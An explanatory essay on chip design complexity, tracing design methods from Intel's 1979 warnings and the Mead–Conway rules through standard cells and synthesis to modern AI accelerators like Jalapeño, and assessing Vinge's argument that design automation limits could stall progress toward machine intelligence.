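# Does the Complexity of Chip Design Limit Progress Toward Machine Intelligence?

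## How a chip is designed, and where complexity enters

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which act as electrical switches, and the metal wires that connect them. The largest AI processors have hundreds of billions of transistors. Designers must decide what each transistor does and where it goes before a factory can make the chip. No team could do this one transistor at a time, so designers use software, reuse blocks from earlier chips, and repeat the same circuits many times.

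Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked chip design to machine intelligence in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He considered the conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most researchers assume. If so, the computers of 1992 would have been as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, before anything "woke up", because of "our inability to automate the design work". Vinge expected the opposite, and described this scenario to show how he might be wrong.

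The argument depends on how much computing power machine intelligence needs and on whether people and their software can design chips that provide it. These questions are largely separate. The first is a matter for neuroscience and experience with AI programs, and the second for engineering. If the requirement is low, a stall in chip design might come too late to matter, and if design keeps pace, even a high requirement may only cause delay.

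### One multiplier, from specification to silicon

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen steps, from planning to volume production. In practice the steps overlap, and engineers who find a fault late have to return to an earlier one. A multiplier is a convenient block to follow through these steps, since neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions and an AI chip contains huge numbers of multipliers.

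People start by writing a specification. For the multiplier, it might require multiplying two eight-bit whole numbers within one tick of the chip's clock, within a given area and power. For a whole chip, managers and senior engineers set the targets by looking at the previous generation and at competitors. Architects then decide how many multipliers the chip should have, how to group them and how to supply them with data from memory. They compare arrangements by simulation, increasingly using AI for part of the search, and decide how much area each block may use.

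Next, engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, a description of the chip's logic from which software can generate gates and wiring. The multiplier may need only one line of code, written with a multiplication sign. A whole chip needs far more code, but Wong and colleagues estimate that a design team writes only 20–30% of it from scratch. The rest comes from older designs or from suppliers of ready-made blocks.

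From here on, electronic design automation (EDA) software does most of the construction. A synthesis program turns the RTL into logic gates, small groups of transistors that each compute a simple function such as AND. It picks the gates from a library made for the factory's manufacturing process. The library for the newest process at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has tens of thousands of entries.

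*DOMAC* (Xue, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast multiplier at this level. An N-bit multiplier first forms N² one-bit products, so the eight-bit version needs 64 AND gates. The products fall into columns of ones, twos, fours and so on, as in long multiplication, and the tallest column holds eight bits. A tree of small adders then shrinks the columns. The most common adder takes three bits from a column and returns two, one in the same column and one carried into the next. For example, three ones make three, which is 11 in binary. After four rounds no column holds more than two bits, and a final adder sums the two remaining rows.

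The line of RTL does not specify most of these details. Eight bits in a column can go to eight positions in 40,320 orders, all of which give the same product, but some are faster than others because signals reach the adders at different times. Each small adder also comes in several versions that trade speed against area. Choosing among these options is a search problem, and *A Compression Tree Generation Method for High Performance VLSI Datapaths* (2026) rates modern synthesis tools as very good at it for a single integer multiplier. The same paper reports that they do less well when the RTL simply adds up several products, because the tool may complete each product with its own final adder before it starts on the sum. The multiplier itself can also be improved. Xue and colleagues tuned the adder tree with the mathematics of neural-network training, and cut delay by up to 6.5% and area by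 up to 25% compared with commercial designs.

Placement software then assigns every gate a position on the chip, and routing software draws the wires, in as many as 19 layers of metal on a fast AI processor. On a chip with a 5 GHz clock, a signal has 0.2 nanoseconds to get through the slowest path between two storage elements. Engineers set the outline, position the large memories and rerun the programs when a signal arrives too late. The result is the layout, the geometric drawing of transistors and wires. Other programs check the layout against the factory's rules and prove that the gates still compute what is specified in the RTL.

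That proof is of little use if the RTL itself is wrong. Verification, which means checking before manufacture that a design does what its specification requires, runs alongside the other steps and employs more engineers than any other job in a chip company. For the multiplier, a test program generates random pairs of numbers and compares the circuit's answers with ordinary software multiplication. Formal tools can prove a property for all inputs, but they often fail on wide arithmetic blocks. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of a project's effort, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at more than 60% of the design cycle. Siemens EDA, one of the three main vendors of design software, surveyed 604 participants for its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) and reported the lowest figure, roughly half of project time. The three figures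 measure slightly different things, but by any of them, verification can take as much as all the other work combined.

Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom, is a recent example of how long chip design takes. It is an accelerator, a chip specialized for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the hiring of the team in the middle of 2024 to the tape-out in November 2025, when the team handed the finished layout to the factory. OpenAI gives nine months, which ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts from the first RTL. So specification and architecture took perhaps seven months, and RTL, verification and physical design took the other nine. A custom chip designed from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware, which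 cites Broadcom's reuse of its own logic and OpenAI's use of its models as reasons for Jalapeño's faster development.

After tape-out, the factory makes masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer, and then puts silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues allow 8 to 12 weeks for the first chips in one passage and three to four months for fabrication in another. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that a typical tape-out takes three to six months and costs tens of millions of dollars, with no guarantee of success.

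Engineers then mount the first chips on test boards and look for faults. Firmware can work around some of them. Others require a respin, a further manufacturing run with new masks, and Wong and colleagues note that the first version rarely goes into production. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of the chip designers surveyed had first-silicon success, meaning a chip fit for production from its first run. By August 2026, Jalapeño had been through three months of this testing, and a second version with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory. Volume production is due to build up over 2027. Even this quick project will have taken about three years from the first hiring to volume production.

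### Three meanings of complexity

People who call a chip complex may mean that it has many transistors, many distinct parts to design, or many interactions to check. These numbers can grow at very different rates.

The eight-bit multiplier described above takes about 2,000 transistors. An engineer who wants 1,024 of them writes a short loop that places copies in a 32-by-32 grid and connects each one to its neighbours. The transistor count rises to about two million, but the team still has only one multiplier and a rule for the connections to design. The regularization factor, a measure from 1979, is the number of devices on a chip divided by the number that someone drew individually. Here it rises 1,024-fold. Jalapeño's matrix engine follows this plan. It is a systolic array, a grid of identical cells that pass numbers to their neighbours.

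This kind of repetition helps only when the work is also repetitive, as it is in the large matrix multiplications that AI relies on. But Shan and colleagues point out that very large grids lose efficiency on matrices whose dimensions do not fit them, and that Jalapeño's designers added support for smaller shapes for this reason.

The number of interactions to check depends on how the parts are connected. The grid has 1,984 links between neighbours but only two kinds, horizontal and vertical, so designers can learn a lot by checking one of each. On a chip where ten different blocks share one memory, any two blocks might interfere with each other, which makes 45 pairs to consider. Fifty different blocks make 1,225 pairs, so five times as many blocks produce 27 times as many pairs. Designers would also have to consider three blocks at once and the order in which events happen, which makes it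 impossible to test every case at that size.

Verification engineers now see much of the trouble in how the parts of a system interact. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) reports that a product can fail when hardware, firmware and power management run together under a real workload, even if every block is correct and every test is complete. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if the problem is seen as large, and Foster acknowledges that the survey cannot establish why first-silicon success has fallen. The mechanism is still plausible, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts, and it does not necessarily depend on transistor count.

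### Silicon complexity and system complexity

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Design* (2001), the design chapter of the chip industry's joint forecast, divides complexity differently, into silicon complexity and system complexity. Silicon complexity covers the physical effects that designers could ignore when transistors were larger. For example, transistors leak current when they are off, signals in one wire disturb those in the next, and two transistors with identical drawings come out of the factory slightly different. System complexity comes from having more transistors in total and more kinds of things on one chip, such as processors, memory, radio circuits and the software that runs on them.

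The multiplier shows why the distinction is useful. Eight-bit multiplication never changes, but a faster or smaller manufacturing process changes the delays of gates and wires, and Xue and colleagues describe the laborious redesign that hand-tuned adder trees then need. Engineers must also make sure the block works with the fastest and slowest transistors the process is likely to produce, with the supply voltage 10% low, and, in a consumer product, at temperatures from 0°C to 105°C. The factory's layout rules for an advanced process can fill more than 1,000 pages. This silicon complexity makes each part more expensive to design, even when the number of parts stays the same.

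Copying spreads much of that effort over every multiplier in the grid, but some problems appear only when the copies run together. A thousand multipliers switching at once, for example, can lower the supply voltage in their part of the chip, which testing one multiplier would never reveal. System complexity arises because the grid has to share memory, power and a schedule with everything else. The roadmap ranked system complexity as by far the larger of the two problems, and predicted that together they would make the complexity of the design process grow faster than exponentially.

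### Paying once and paying per copy

A company pays for a design once, however many chips it sells. The roadmap breaks this cost into salaries, software licences and computing equipment, each multiplied by the time the design takes, so delays make the design more expensive. Masks are also a one-time cost, unless the chip needs a respin and the company has to buy some or all of them again. The company pays for silicon, memory and assembly for every chip it makes.

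Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost per unit of the B200, an Nvidia AI accelerator. Memory costs about $2,900, and packaging, which joins the pieces of silicon, costs $1,100. The logic dies, which hold the multipliers, account for less than 15% of the total. The estimate leaves out research and development. Nvidia's chief executive has put spending on its modern GPU architectures and designs at more than $10 billion, Tom's Hardware reports, and Epoch AI assumes 4.5 to 5.0 million units of the Blackwell generation, to which the B200 belongs. Spread over those units, $10 billion comes to $2,000 to $2,200 each. This is rough, since the $10 billion may cover more than these chips, but it suggests that development costs over twice as much per unit as making the logic dies, and only about a third as much as making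 the whole module. If Nvidia sold 50,000 units instead, development would cost $200,000 per unit.

Estimates for a single chip are lower and more doubtful. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Semiconductor Engineering is sceptical of such numbers. It argues that if the $542 million the same firm predicted for a 5-nanometre chip in 2018 were right, only two or three such chips would exist. Companies reuse much of their software and tools, which lowers the cost. Even if the $725 million is accurate, it adds $145 to each chip when five million are made, and $72,500 when ten thousand are made. High design costs therefore mainly limit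 how many *different* chips companies can afford to develop, and much less how many copies of a successful one they can make.

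## 1979: design effort begins to outgrow manufacturing

In January 1979 the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) held a conference on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), then the name for the coming generation of chips with 100,000 to a million transistors. Intel's most complex processor at the time, the 8086, had 29,000. Two speakers from Intel thought manufacturing was about to outpace design. Gordon Moore, one of the company's founders, worried about what design would cost and what the new chips would be used for, while Bill Lattin worried about how long they would take to draw.

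### Moore's arithmetic

The number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year for about 15 years. Moore (1979), in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?*, expected this to slow to one doubling every two years, because designers had already eliminated most of the unused area on a chip.

Moore also plotted the person-months that companies spent defining, designing and laying out a product, starting with the first planar transistor in 1959. This effort doubled every 2⅔ years, while the number of devices doubled every two. At these rates, the number of devices grows 16-fold in eight years and effort grows 8-fold, so effort per device halves over that time, falling about 8% a year.

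The rising cost of a person-month cancels the gain in productivity. Moore assumed that this cost would grow 10% a year, partly because designers needed more and more computer support. After eight years a person-month costs 2.14 times as much, so eight times the effort costs about 17 times as much. With 16 times as many devices, the cost per device rises 7%. Moore rounded this to a constant design cost per device and a total design cost that doubles every two years.

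Making a chip cost about the same however many devices it held, so the manufacturing cost per device was halving every two years while the design cost per device stayed constant. Moore concluded that design was becoming the dominant cost. This conclusion depends heavily on the 10% figure, though. US prices in general were rising at a similar rate in the late 1970s, so the design cost per device was probably still falling in real terms.

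A company can afford an expensive design if it sells enough copies, but Moore doubted that many products of this size would sell in large numbers. Memory was the exception, because every computer needs a lot of it and the same memory design works in many machines. "Beyond memory, I haven't the slightest idea on how to take advantage of VLSI," he wrote. Few of the products Intel introduced in 1977 and 1978 came near the limit of what its factories could make. The factories could already have produced processors and peripheral chips two or three times as complex, if anyone had worked out what such chips should do.

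### The crisis of 1965 to 1968

*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), a history by people who worked on the company's processors and design tools, points out that Moore's original 1965 paper on the growth of chips had already raised the possibility that design would not keep up. Trouble followed almost at once and appears as a gap between 1965 and 1968 in Moore's 1979 graph of the most complex chips on sale. During those years, companies could hardly find a product that came close to the limit.

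They had been trying to divide large computers into blocks that would each fit on one chip. Bigger blocks needed more external connections than the chip packages of the time could provide. Each block also tended to be useful in only one place in one computer, so the number of different parts grew rapidly. Moore remembered discussions about how to design, make and test several hundred new types of part every week, with perhaps 10 to 100 copies of each.

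Engineers tried to meet this demand with better design methods. One was the gate array, a chip with a standard set of transistors that designers customize by changing only the metal wiring. By 1966, IBM's engineers also had software that captured circuits on a graphical display, checked them for errors and converted them into mask patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*. But Moore thought that tools powerful enough for hundreds of part types had been slow to come, with successful results appearing only shortly before he spoke.

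The crisis ended because chip companies found other products to make. A calculator needed only about four chips, in packages with 40 leads each, and calculators sold in large enough numbers to cover the design cost. Memory chips were useful everywhere, and needed few leads once designers put the decoding circuits on the chip. The microprocessor extended this approach in the 1970s, since customers could adapt a single design to many uses by writing software. Moore said the industry had "simply circumvented" its old problems rather than solving them. Makers of large computers still needed many types of chips in small volumes, and often coped by using simpler chips.

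A shortage of design capacity can end without any improvement in design if companies find a product that needs only a few designs, each made in large numbers. AI chips later became another such product. In 1979, however, the microprocessor itself was becoming hard to design.

### Lattin's estimate and the regularization factor

Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, concentrated on layout, which he called the most expensive and time-consuming part of chip design. A layout designer drew, checked and corrected five to ten devices a day, and interactive drawing systems had not changed this rate. Design methods were six or seven years old, while chips had become four times as complex in the previous two years.

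Lattin expected processors to have well over 100,000 transistors by 1982. Laying out 100,000 devices would take 40 person-years at ten devices per person per day, or 80 at five, assuming 250 working days a year. Lattin estimated 60 person-years for layout and another 60 for debugging. He thought a layout effort of that size would be almost impossible to manage, and that manufacturers would therefore be unable to use their own technology in good time, at least for complex logic.

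The estimate did not apply to memory chips, because a designer draws one memory cell and software copies it. Lattin proposed building processors the same way as far as possible, from regular structures such as read-only memories (ROMs) and programmable logic arrays, which are grids whose logic function depends on where the designer places transistors. To measure progress, he introduced the regularization factor, the total number of devices divided by the number drawn. The total includes every possible transistor position in a ROM or logic array, used or not. For single-chip microcomputers, the count excludes program and data memory, because including them would make almost any such chip look regular.

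| Processor | Total devices | Drawn devices | Regularization factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8080 | 4,600 | 4,300 | 1.06 |
| 8085 | 6,200 | 2,000 | 3.10 |
| 8086 | 29,000 | 6,600 | 4.4 |

Lattin's analysis suggested that layout effort could be cut by a factor of 10 to 20, which would reduce 60 person-years to between 3 and 6. Lattin estimated that layout in 1982 would then take 5 person-years.

His figures also show that Intel had already started making its layouts more regular. From the 8080 to the 8086, the total number of devices grew more than sixfold, but the number that people drew grew by only about half. The estimate of 60 person-years for layout assumes a chip made entirely of irregular logic, with a regularity factor of 1. At the 8086's factor of 4.4, the same chip would need about 14 person-years of layout, a large but manageable amount. The other 60 person-years, for debugging, are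 harder to discount because Lattin expected regular layouts to be easier to check but did not estimate how much debugging they would save.

### Simpler rules and shared factories

Carver Mead, a Caltech professor and Intel consultant, gave a keynote at the same conference. In *VLSI and Technological Innovation*, Mead (1979) compared the wires on a chip to city streets one block apart. On that scale, a chip from the mid-1960s would be the size of a small town, which most people can navigate from memory. A 1979 microprocessor would cover the Los Angeles basin, and the streets of a chip with details one micrometre wide would cover California and Nevada.

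Mead had been working on this problem since 1976 with Lynn Conway, a computer architect at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). They set out to remove most of the detail that a designer had to know. Conway (2012) recalls in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* that each manufacturing process had its own book of layout rules, often 40 pages or more, and that layout designers used odd angles and curves to save tiny amounts of area. In 1977 Conway replaced these books with two pages of rules that gave every width and spacing as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda). Metal wires, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart. In a process where λ was 3 micrometres, the narrowest metal wire was 9 micrometres wide. When a finer process reduced λ to 2.5 micrometres, that wire shrank to 7.5 micrometres without having to be redrawn.

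The rest of the method was hierarchical. A designer first described the chip as registers, which store numbers, with logic between them and a controller to set the order of operations. Each part then became an array of small cells, drawn to the same pitch so that neighbours connected when placed side by side. Someone who knew how computers worked could follow a design down to individual transistors without being an expert in any of the levels. *A Design Methodology for High-Performance, General-Purpose VLSI* (Hammerstrom and Kravitz, 1986) describes a similar discipline that Intel developed for its iAPX 432 processor, with ideas borrowed from software engineering. The team splits the chip into modules, agrees on how they connect, and only then designs the inside of each one. Engineers can simulate the design at each level and compare it with the level above.

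Simple rules waste some area and speed. Mead accepted this but argued that tuning a product and a process to each other might improve performance by perhaps a factor of two, while better system architecture might improve it by a factor of a thousand or more. Since a denser process would arrive soon, a team that finished early with a loose layout could overtake one that was still trying to fit transistors closer together.

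The rules also let designers work outside the company that owned the factory. Mead observed that one group has the least information to pass to another once the layout is complete, because the remaining work depends on the process, not the product. He proposed that a few well-funded firms manufacture chips as a service for many small design groups. Conway's group at PARC tried this with students. In the autumn of 1979 they collected 82 designs by 124 people at 12 universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and combined them so that many projects shared the same masks and wafers. Packaged chips were on their way to the students 29 days after the deadline. The next run included 171 projects. PARC then handed the service to the University of Southern California, where it became MOSIS, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA.

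These designs showed that a factory can make working chips from files sent by strangers. Most were far smaller than a commercial processor, so they could not show that a company would finish a 100,000-transistor design on time. The work also trained many designers. By Conway's count, 120 universities were teaching the method within two years, and Lyon, a member of the PARC group, reported that people outside the semiconductor companies were already becoming independent chip designers.

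David Patterson and Carlo Séquin at Berkeley wanted to make processors easier to design. In *A VLSI RISC* (1982), they argued that processors with increasingly elaborate instructions took longer to design and contained more errors. Their RISC I had 31 instructions, most of them simple operations on registers, and left the rest to software. They reported that it competed well with other microprocessors and minicomputers of the day.

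### Standard cells and logic synthesis

Regular structures do not help with control logic, the part of a processor that sets the order and timing of operations, because little in it repeats. Companies turned to standard cells for this part. A standard cell is a finished drawing of a small circuit, such as a logic gate or a one-bit store, that designers can reuse. The cells all have the same height, so software can arrange them in rows and run the wires between the rows.

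*Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (Shirriff, 2024) traces the use of standard cells, or predesigned gates, to Bell Labs in the early 1970s, before the warnings of 1979. It notes that the magazine *Electronics* still called such methods futuristic in 1980. They spread in the mid-1980s, when faster computers and better software made them practical. Intel's move from NMOS to CMOS circuits also helped. An NMOS gate worked only if its transistors had the right sizes relative to each other, and engineers took pride in clever special cases. The CMOS gates in the 386 gave correct logic levels whatever the transistor sizes, so engineers gave up much less by taking gates from a library.

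The 386 team adopted automatic layout fairly late, when the project was behind schedule. This was risky because a layout that was too large would have been impossible to manufacture. The team placed the cells with TimberWolf, a program by a Berkeley graduate student that moves cells at random to bring connected ones closer together. At first the program accepts many moves that make the arrangement worse, which keeps it from settling too early on a mediocre one, and it gradually accepts fewer of them. Intel's own software drew the wires, trying repeatedly to find the narrowest channel that would hold them.

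In this way the team laid out 2,254 gates, with more than 10,000 transistors, in seven weeks. At Lattin's rate of five to ten devices a day, that would have taken roughly 30 to 60 layout designers. But 10,000 transistors are less than 4% of the chip's 275,000. If the software placed only these gates, most of the remaining transistors must have been in regular structures, such as the ROM and the circuits that handle numbers, which designers typically drew for one bit and repeated 32 times. Lattin's remedy covered most of the chip, and automatic layout handled irregular logic that would have taken far more labour per transistor to lay out by hand.

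Engineers still had to choose the gates themselves. For the 286, Intel's engineers wrote an RTL model of the processor, translated it into circuit diagrams by hand, then simulated both and compared their signals at every clock cycle. They had to make any change in both versions. Logic synthesis automates this translation. The 386 team used Berkeley's programs for some of it. For the 486, Intel built a complete system that simplified each block of control logic into a network of generic gates, replaced these with cells from the library, and placed and wired the result. Gelsinger and colleagues call it the first RTL-to-layout system used in a major microprocessor project.

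As late as June 1986, Hammerstrom and Kravitz wrote that fully automatic synthesis could not handle a typical 32-bit processor effectively. Intel's 486 project started that year, and its director, Gene Hill, had to decide whether to rely on synthesis code written by Berkeley students or also run a more conservative plan. He chose to rely on the students' code, and gave up 15 engineering positions to the department that would turn it into a working system. Intel used synthesis only for the control logic, and designers still drew the arithmetic circuits by hand for speed and density.

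Smaller companies could soon buy similar methods. Doug Fairbairn, who had worked with Conway at PARC, left to help found VLSI Technology. The company's *Cell Based Design Users Guide* (1988) explains how to combine standard cells, software-generated blocks and larger ready-made parts on a single chip.

### The forecast against Intel's processors

Lattin warned that the industry would make poor use of its technology unless design methods changed, so the processors of the 1980s are a test of how much the new methods achieved. The last column below applies his rate of 60 person-years of layout and 60 of debugging per 100,000 transistors to chips that companies built.

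| Processor | Introduced | Transistors | Recorded effort | Design time | Lattin's rate (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | no team size given | not given | 161 |
| 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 50 person-years planned | about 3 years | 330 |
| 80486 | 1989 | 1,200,000 | team of 100 people in the end | about 3 years | 1,440 |

Design difficulties did not visibly slow the growth in transistor counts, which roughly matched Moore's prediction. From the 8086 in 1978 to the 486 in 1989, the number of transistors in Intel's leading processors doubled every 2.05 years on average.

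The design effort is harder to establish. Intel planned 50 person-years for the 386, and Shirriff reports that the team finished ahead of schedule. But *Intel's 386 processor was a game changer*, a TechRadar article, puts development at around $100 million, or $2 million per planned person-year. The two figures clearly do not cover the same work, and the true effort may have been well above 50 person-years. Even 150 would be less than half of what Lattin's rate implies. The 386 team also had a head start because it began with the 286's modules and kept some of them almost unchanged.

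The 486 inherited much less. If 100 people had worked on it for the full three years, it would have taken 300 person-years, about a fifth of the 1,440 needed at Lattin's rate. The real number was probably lower, since the team reached 100 people only at the end. On these rough figures, Intel designed several times as many transistors per person-year as Lattin's rate implies, but it is unclear whether its productivity improved further between the 386 and the 486. Total effort kept rising, perhaps faster than on Moore's curve, where it would have grown by a factor of 2.8 between 1985 and 1989.

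Intel could pay for this because its processors sold in the numbers that Moore had thought necessary. In 1991, six years after its launch, the 386 still brought in around half of the company's revenue. Intel also found uses for the million transistors Moore had asked about, and one of them was memory after all. The 486 has an 8-kilobyte cache, a small fast memory for the data and instructions the processor is using. At the usual six transistors per bit, the cache takes up about 393,000 transistors, a third of the chip's total. Some of the rest went to a floating-point unit, which had been a separate chip before, and to circuits that work on several instructions at once.

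Manufacturing evidently did limit some products other than memory in the decade after 1979, although Moore had said that year that it was not what limited them. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel's secret is out* (1989) reports that Leslie Kohn, the chief architect of Intel's i860 processor, had earlier spent almost 18 months on a design that needed more transistors than one chip could hold.

The new methods did much less to reduce debugging, the other half of Lattin's estimate. Synthesis prevents mistakes in translating RTL into gates, but not mistakes in the RTL itself. On the 386, simulating the RTL took up most of the design team's computing for the first time.

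## 1993: the forecast that hardware progress would stall on design work

When Vinge spoke at a NASA symposium in March 1993, processors were still growing at roughly the rate Moore had expected. His paper for the symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), forecast that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such minds could create better ones in ever shorter times. He called this event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. His dates rested largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, so a halt in that growth would undo the forecast.

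Nobody knew how far hardware was from matching the brain. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that a mind could run on something other than living tissue, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power. The majority accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, which is the conjecture behind the stall Vinge described.

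### The argument in steps

Vinge gave the stall only a few sentences and left out some of the reasoning. With the missing steps added, the argument goes like this:

1. A brain does up to ten billion times as much computing as the largest machines of 1992.
2. No machine will match human intelligence until its hardware roughly matches the brain.
3. Hardware that powerful is many generations of chips away, and each generation is harder to design than the last.
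4. People cannot keep up with this by themselves, so machines must take over more and more of the design work.
5. Machines that fall short of human intelligence cannot take over enough of it.
6. Design therefore falls behind in the early 2000s, hardware levels off, and no machine ever reaches the power of a brain.

Vinge offers the first step as a conjecture and cites two works on neurons in support. He defends the second step elsewhere in the paper, where he allows one far-fetched exception, a mind that runs slowly on weaker hardware. On hardware 1,000 times too weak, such a mind would need almost three years for a day's thought, and on hardware ten billion times too weak, it would need 317 years for a second's thought. He gives no argument for steps 3 to 5 and cites nothing on chip design.

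The ten-billion-fold gap matters less than it appears to. It amounts to about 33 doublings, so hardware that doubles in speed every two years would close it in 66 years, around 2058. Supercomputer speeds were growing much faster than that. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives speeds of a billion calculations a second in 1990 and a trillion in 1998, by which time the largest machines combined thousands of microprocessors. At that pace the gap would close by about 2019. A high estimate of the brain's computing power lengthens the wait and gives design more time to fall behind, but the halt comes from steps 4 and 5.

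Vinge seems to have seen it this way too. He adds in brackets that hardware might level off in the same way if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against the possibility of thinking machines, turned out to be right. Their objections do not depend on how much computing a neuron does. They would lead to the same stall only because no intelligent machine would then be built to take over chip design.

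The key sentence differs slightly between the paper's two versions. At the symposium, Vinge blamed an "inability to automate the complexity of the design work" needed to sustain the "hardware trend curves". In the edited version, Vinge dropped the word "complexity" and wrote of design work "needed to support further hardware improvements". Read literally, the first version means that hardware falls behind its trend but could still improve, while the second means that it stops improving. Vinge probably intended no change in meaning, since both versions go on to describe very powerful hardware that nobody can improve further. But the symposium wording is closer to Lattin's worry in 1979 that design would be too slow to keep up with what factories could make.

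### Whether chip design takes general intelligence

Both versions quote the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then build an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Vinge's stall also depends on the link between intelligence and the ability to design machines. In his scenario, though, the explosion never starts, because machines need better chips to become intelligent, better chips require automated design, and only an intelligent machine can automate design.

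This is a deadlock only if automation has to come all at once, and in practice it came piece by piece. Intel's engineers designed the 486 on computers that were far from intelligent, using synthesis code written by students, and engineers could then use 486 computers to design later chips. Each generation of machines has to help only a little more with design work than the previous one did.

If transistor counts double every two years, they rise about 1,000-fold in 20 years. If a company employs ten times as many designers by then, each must handle about 100 times as many transistors. Repetition, reuse and software can all contribute to this 100-fold increase, and the calculation doesn't require the software to be intelligent.

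Vinge described the kind of tool that might do this. He listed computer-aided design among the programs that already freed people from most low-level drudgery, and he expected automation to replace jobs at higher and higher levels. He also recommended that people and computers work as teams on hill-climbing problems, with the program improving a solution by small changes and the person guiding it by intuition. Placing standard cells is one such problem, and TimberWolf had helped Intel's engineers do it on the 386. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it an easier road to superhuman ability than AI alone. He did not connect the approach with the stall, although it offers a way around step 5.

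Step 5 still has some merit, because narrow tools may run out of work that suits them. Suppose software takes over 90% of the design effort, and the remaining 10%, such as deciding what the chip should do, grows in step with the number of transistors. The tenfold saving is gone after 3.3 doublings of the transistor count, or less than seven years. Software then has to take over 90% of the remaining work, and a larger share of that work calls for judgement. On these assumptions, design eventually needs something like general intelligence.

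The doubtful assumption is that design work grows with the number of transistors. Extra copies of one multiplier add transistors but require hardly any new design decisions, so the stall Vinge described would affect chips with many different parts well before chips that repeat the same part.

### The version of 2005

Vinge came close to this distinction twelve years later. In an April talk at the USENIX conference, Vinge (2005) described four scenarios. Three of them differ in whether exponential growth collapses, levels off, or continues long enough to produce the Singularity. He called the one in which growth levels off "Legacy Software Forever". In this scenario, either hardware engineers run out of ideas or programmers cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. Huge software projects fail, and programs get bigger while delivering less. Eventually research in physics and materials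 science flounders as well, and hardware stops improving.

The cause is broader than in the 1993 forecast, because bad software holds back all the research that hardware depends on, not just chip design. In a second talk that September, Vinge (2005) listed three symptoms to watch for: failures of large software projects, demand for hardware that lags behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research.

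In both talks, Vinge offered a rule for how this might happen, as Murphy's answer to Moore. He suggested that the maximum effectiveness of a software system is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware it runs on. Under this rule, when hardware goes from 1,000 to a million to a billion units of power, software goes from 3 to 6 to 9, so it only triples while hardware improves a million-fold. Design tools are software, so if they followed the rule, they would improve linearly while chips grew exponentially, and would fall behind. Vinge gave no data for the rule and did not say how to measure effectiveness.

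Even if progress saturated, Vinge thought, some hardware would very likely continue to improve, such as "simple, large structures (RAM and DSP logic)". RAM is a computer's working memory. DSP, or digital signal processing, is arithmetic on streams of numbers, such as digitized sound or video, and is mostly multiplication and addition. He had already hinted at this in the 1993 paper, where he imagined that signal processing might become "awesome" although nothing ever woke up.

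The exception is more important than its place in the talk suggests. Neural networks rely on the same arithmetic and on memory, so hardware for them could keep improving even if elaborate processors did not. Elsewhere in the talk, under the Singularity scenario, Vinge expected hardware to become good enough for neural networks and programming to become partly a matter of training. If that is right, the stagnation scenario is incomplete, because people who cannot manage complex software could instead train networks on the simple hardware that is still improving.

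Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely future short of a catastrophe, but he continued to consider the alternative. Two years later he devoted a talk to it, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007).

### How much computing a brain does

The other half of the argument concerns the size of the gap. Moravec began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it comparatively well and robot vision programs do similar work. About a million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain. Each one signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second, and a vision program needs roughly 100 instructions to produce one such signal. So a computer that replaces the retina has to perform

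1,000,000 fibres × 10 signals per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain. In a later version, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, Moravec compared weights instead. The retina has 0.02 grams of processing circuitry and the brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much. He rounded the result to the same 10¹⁴.

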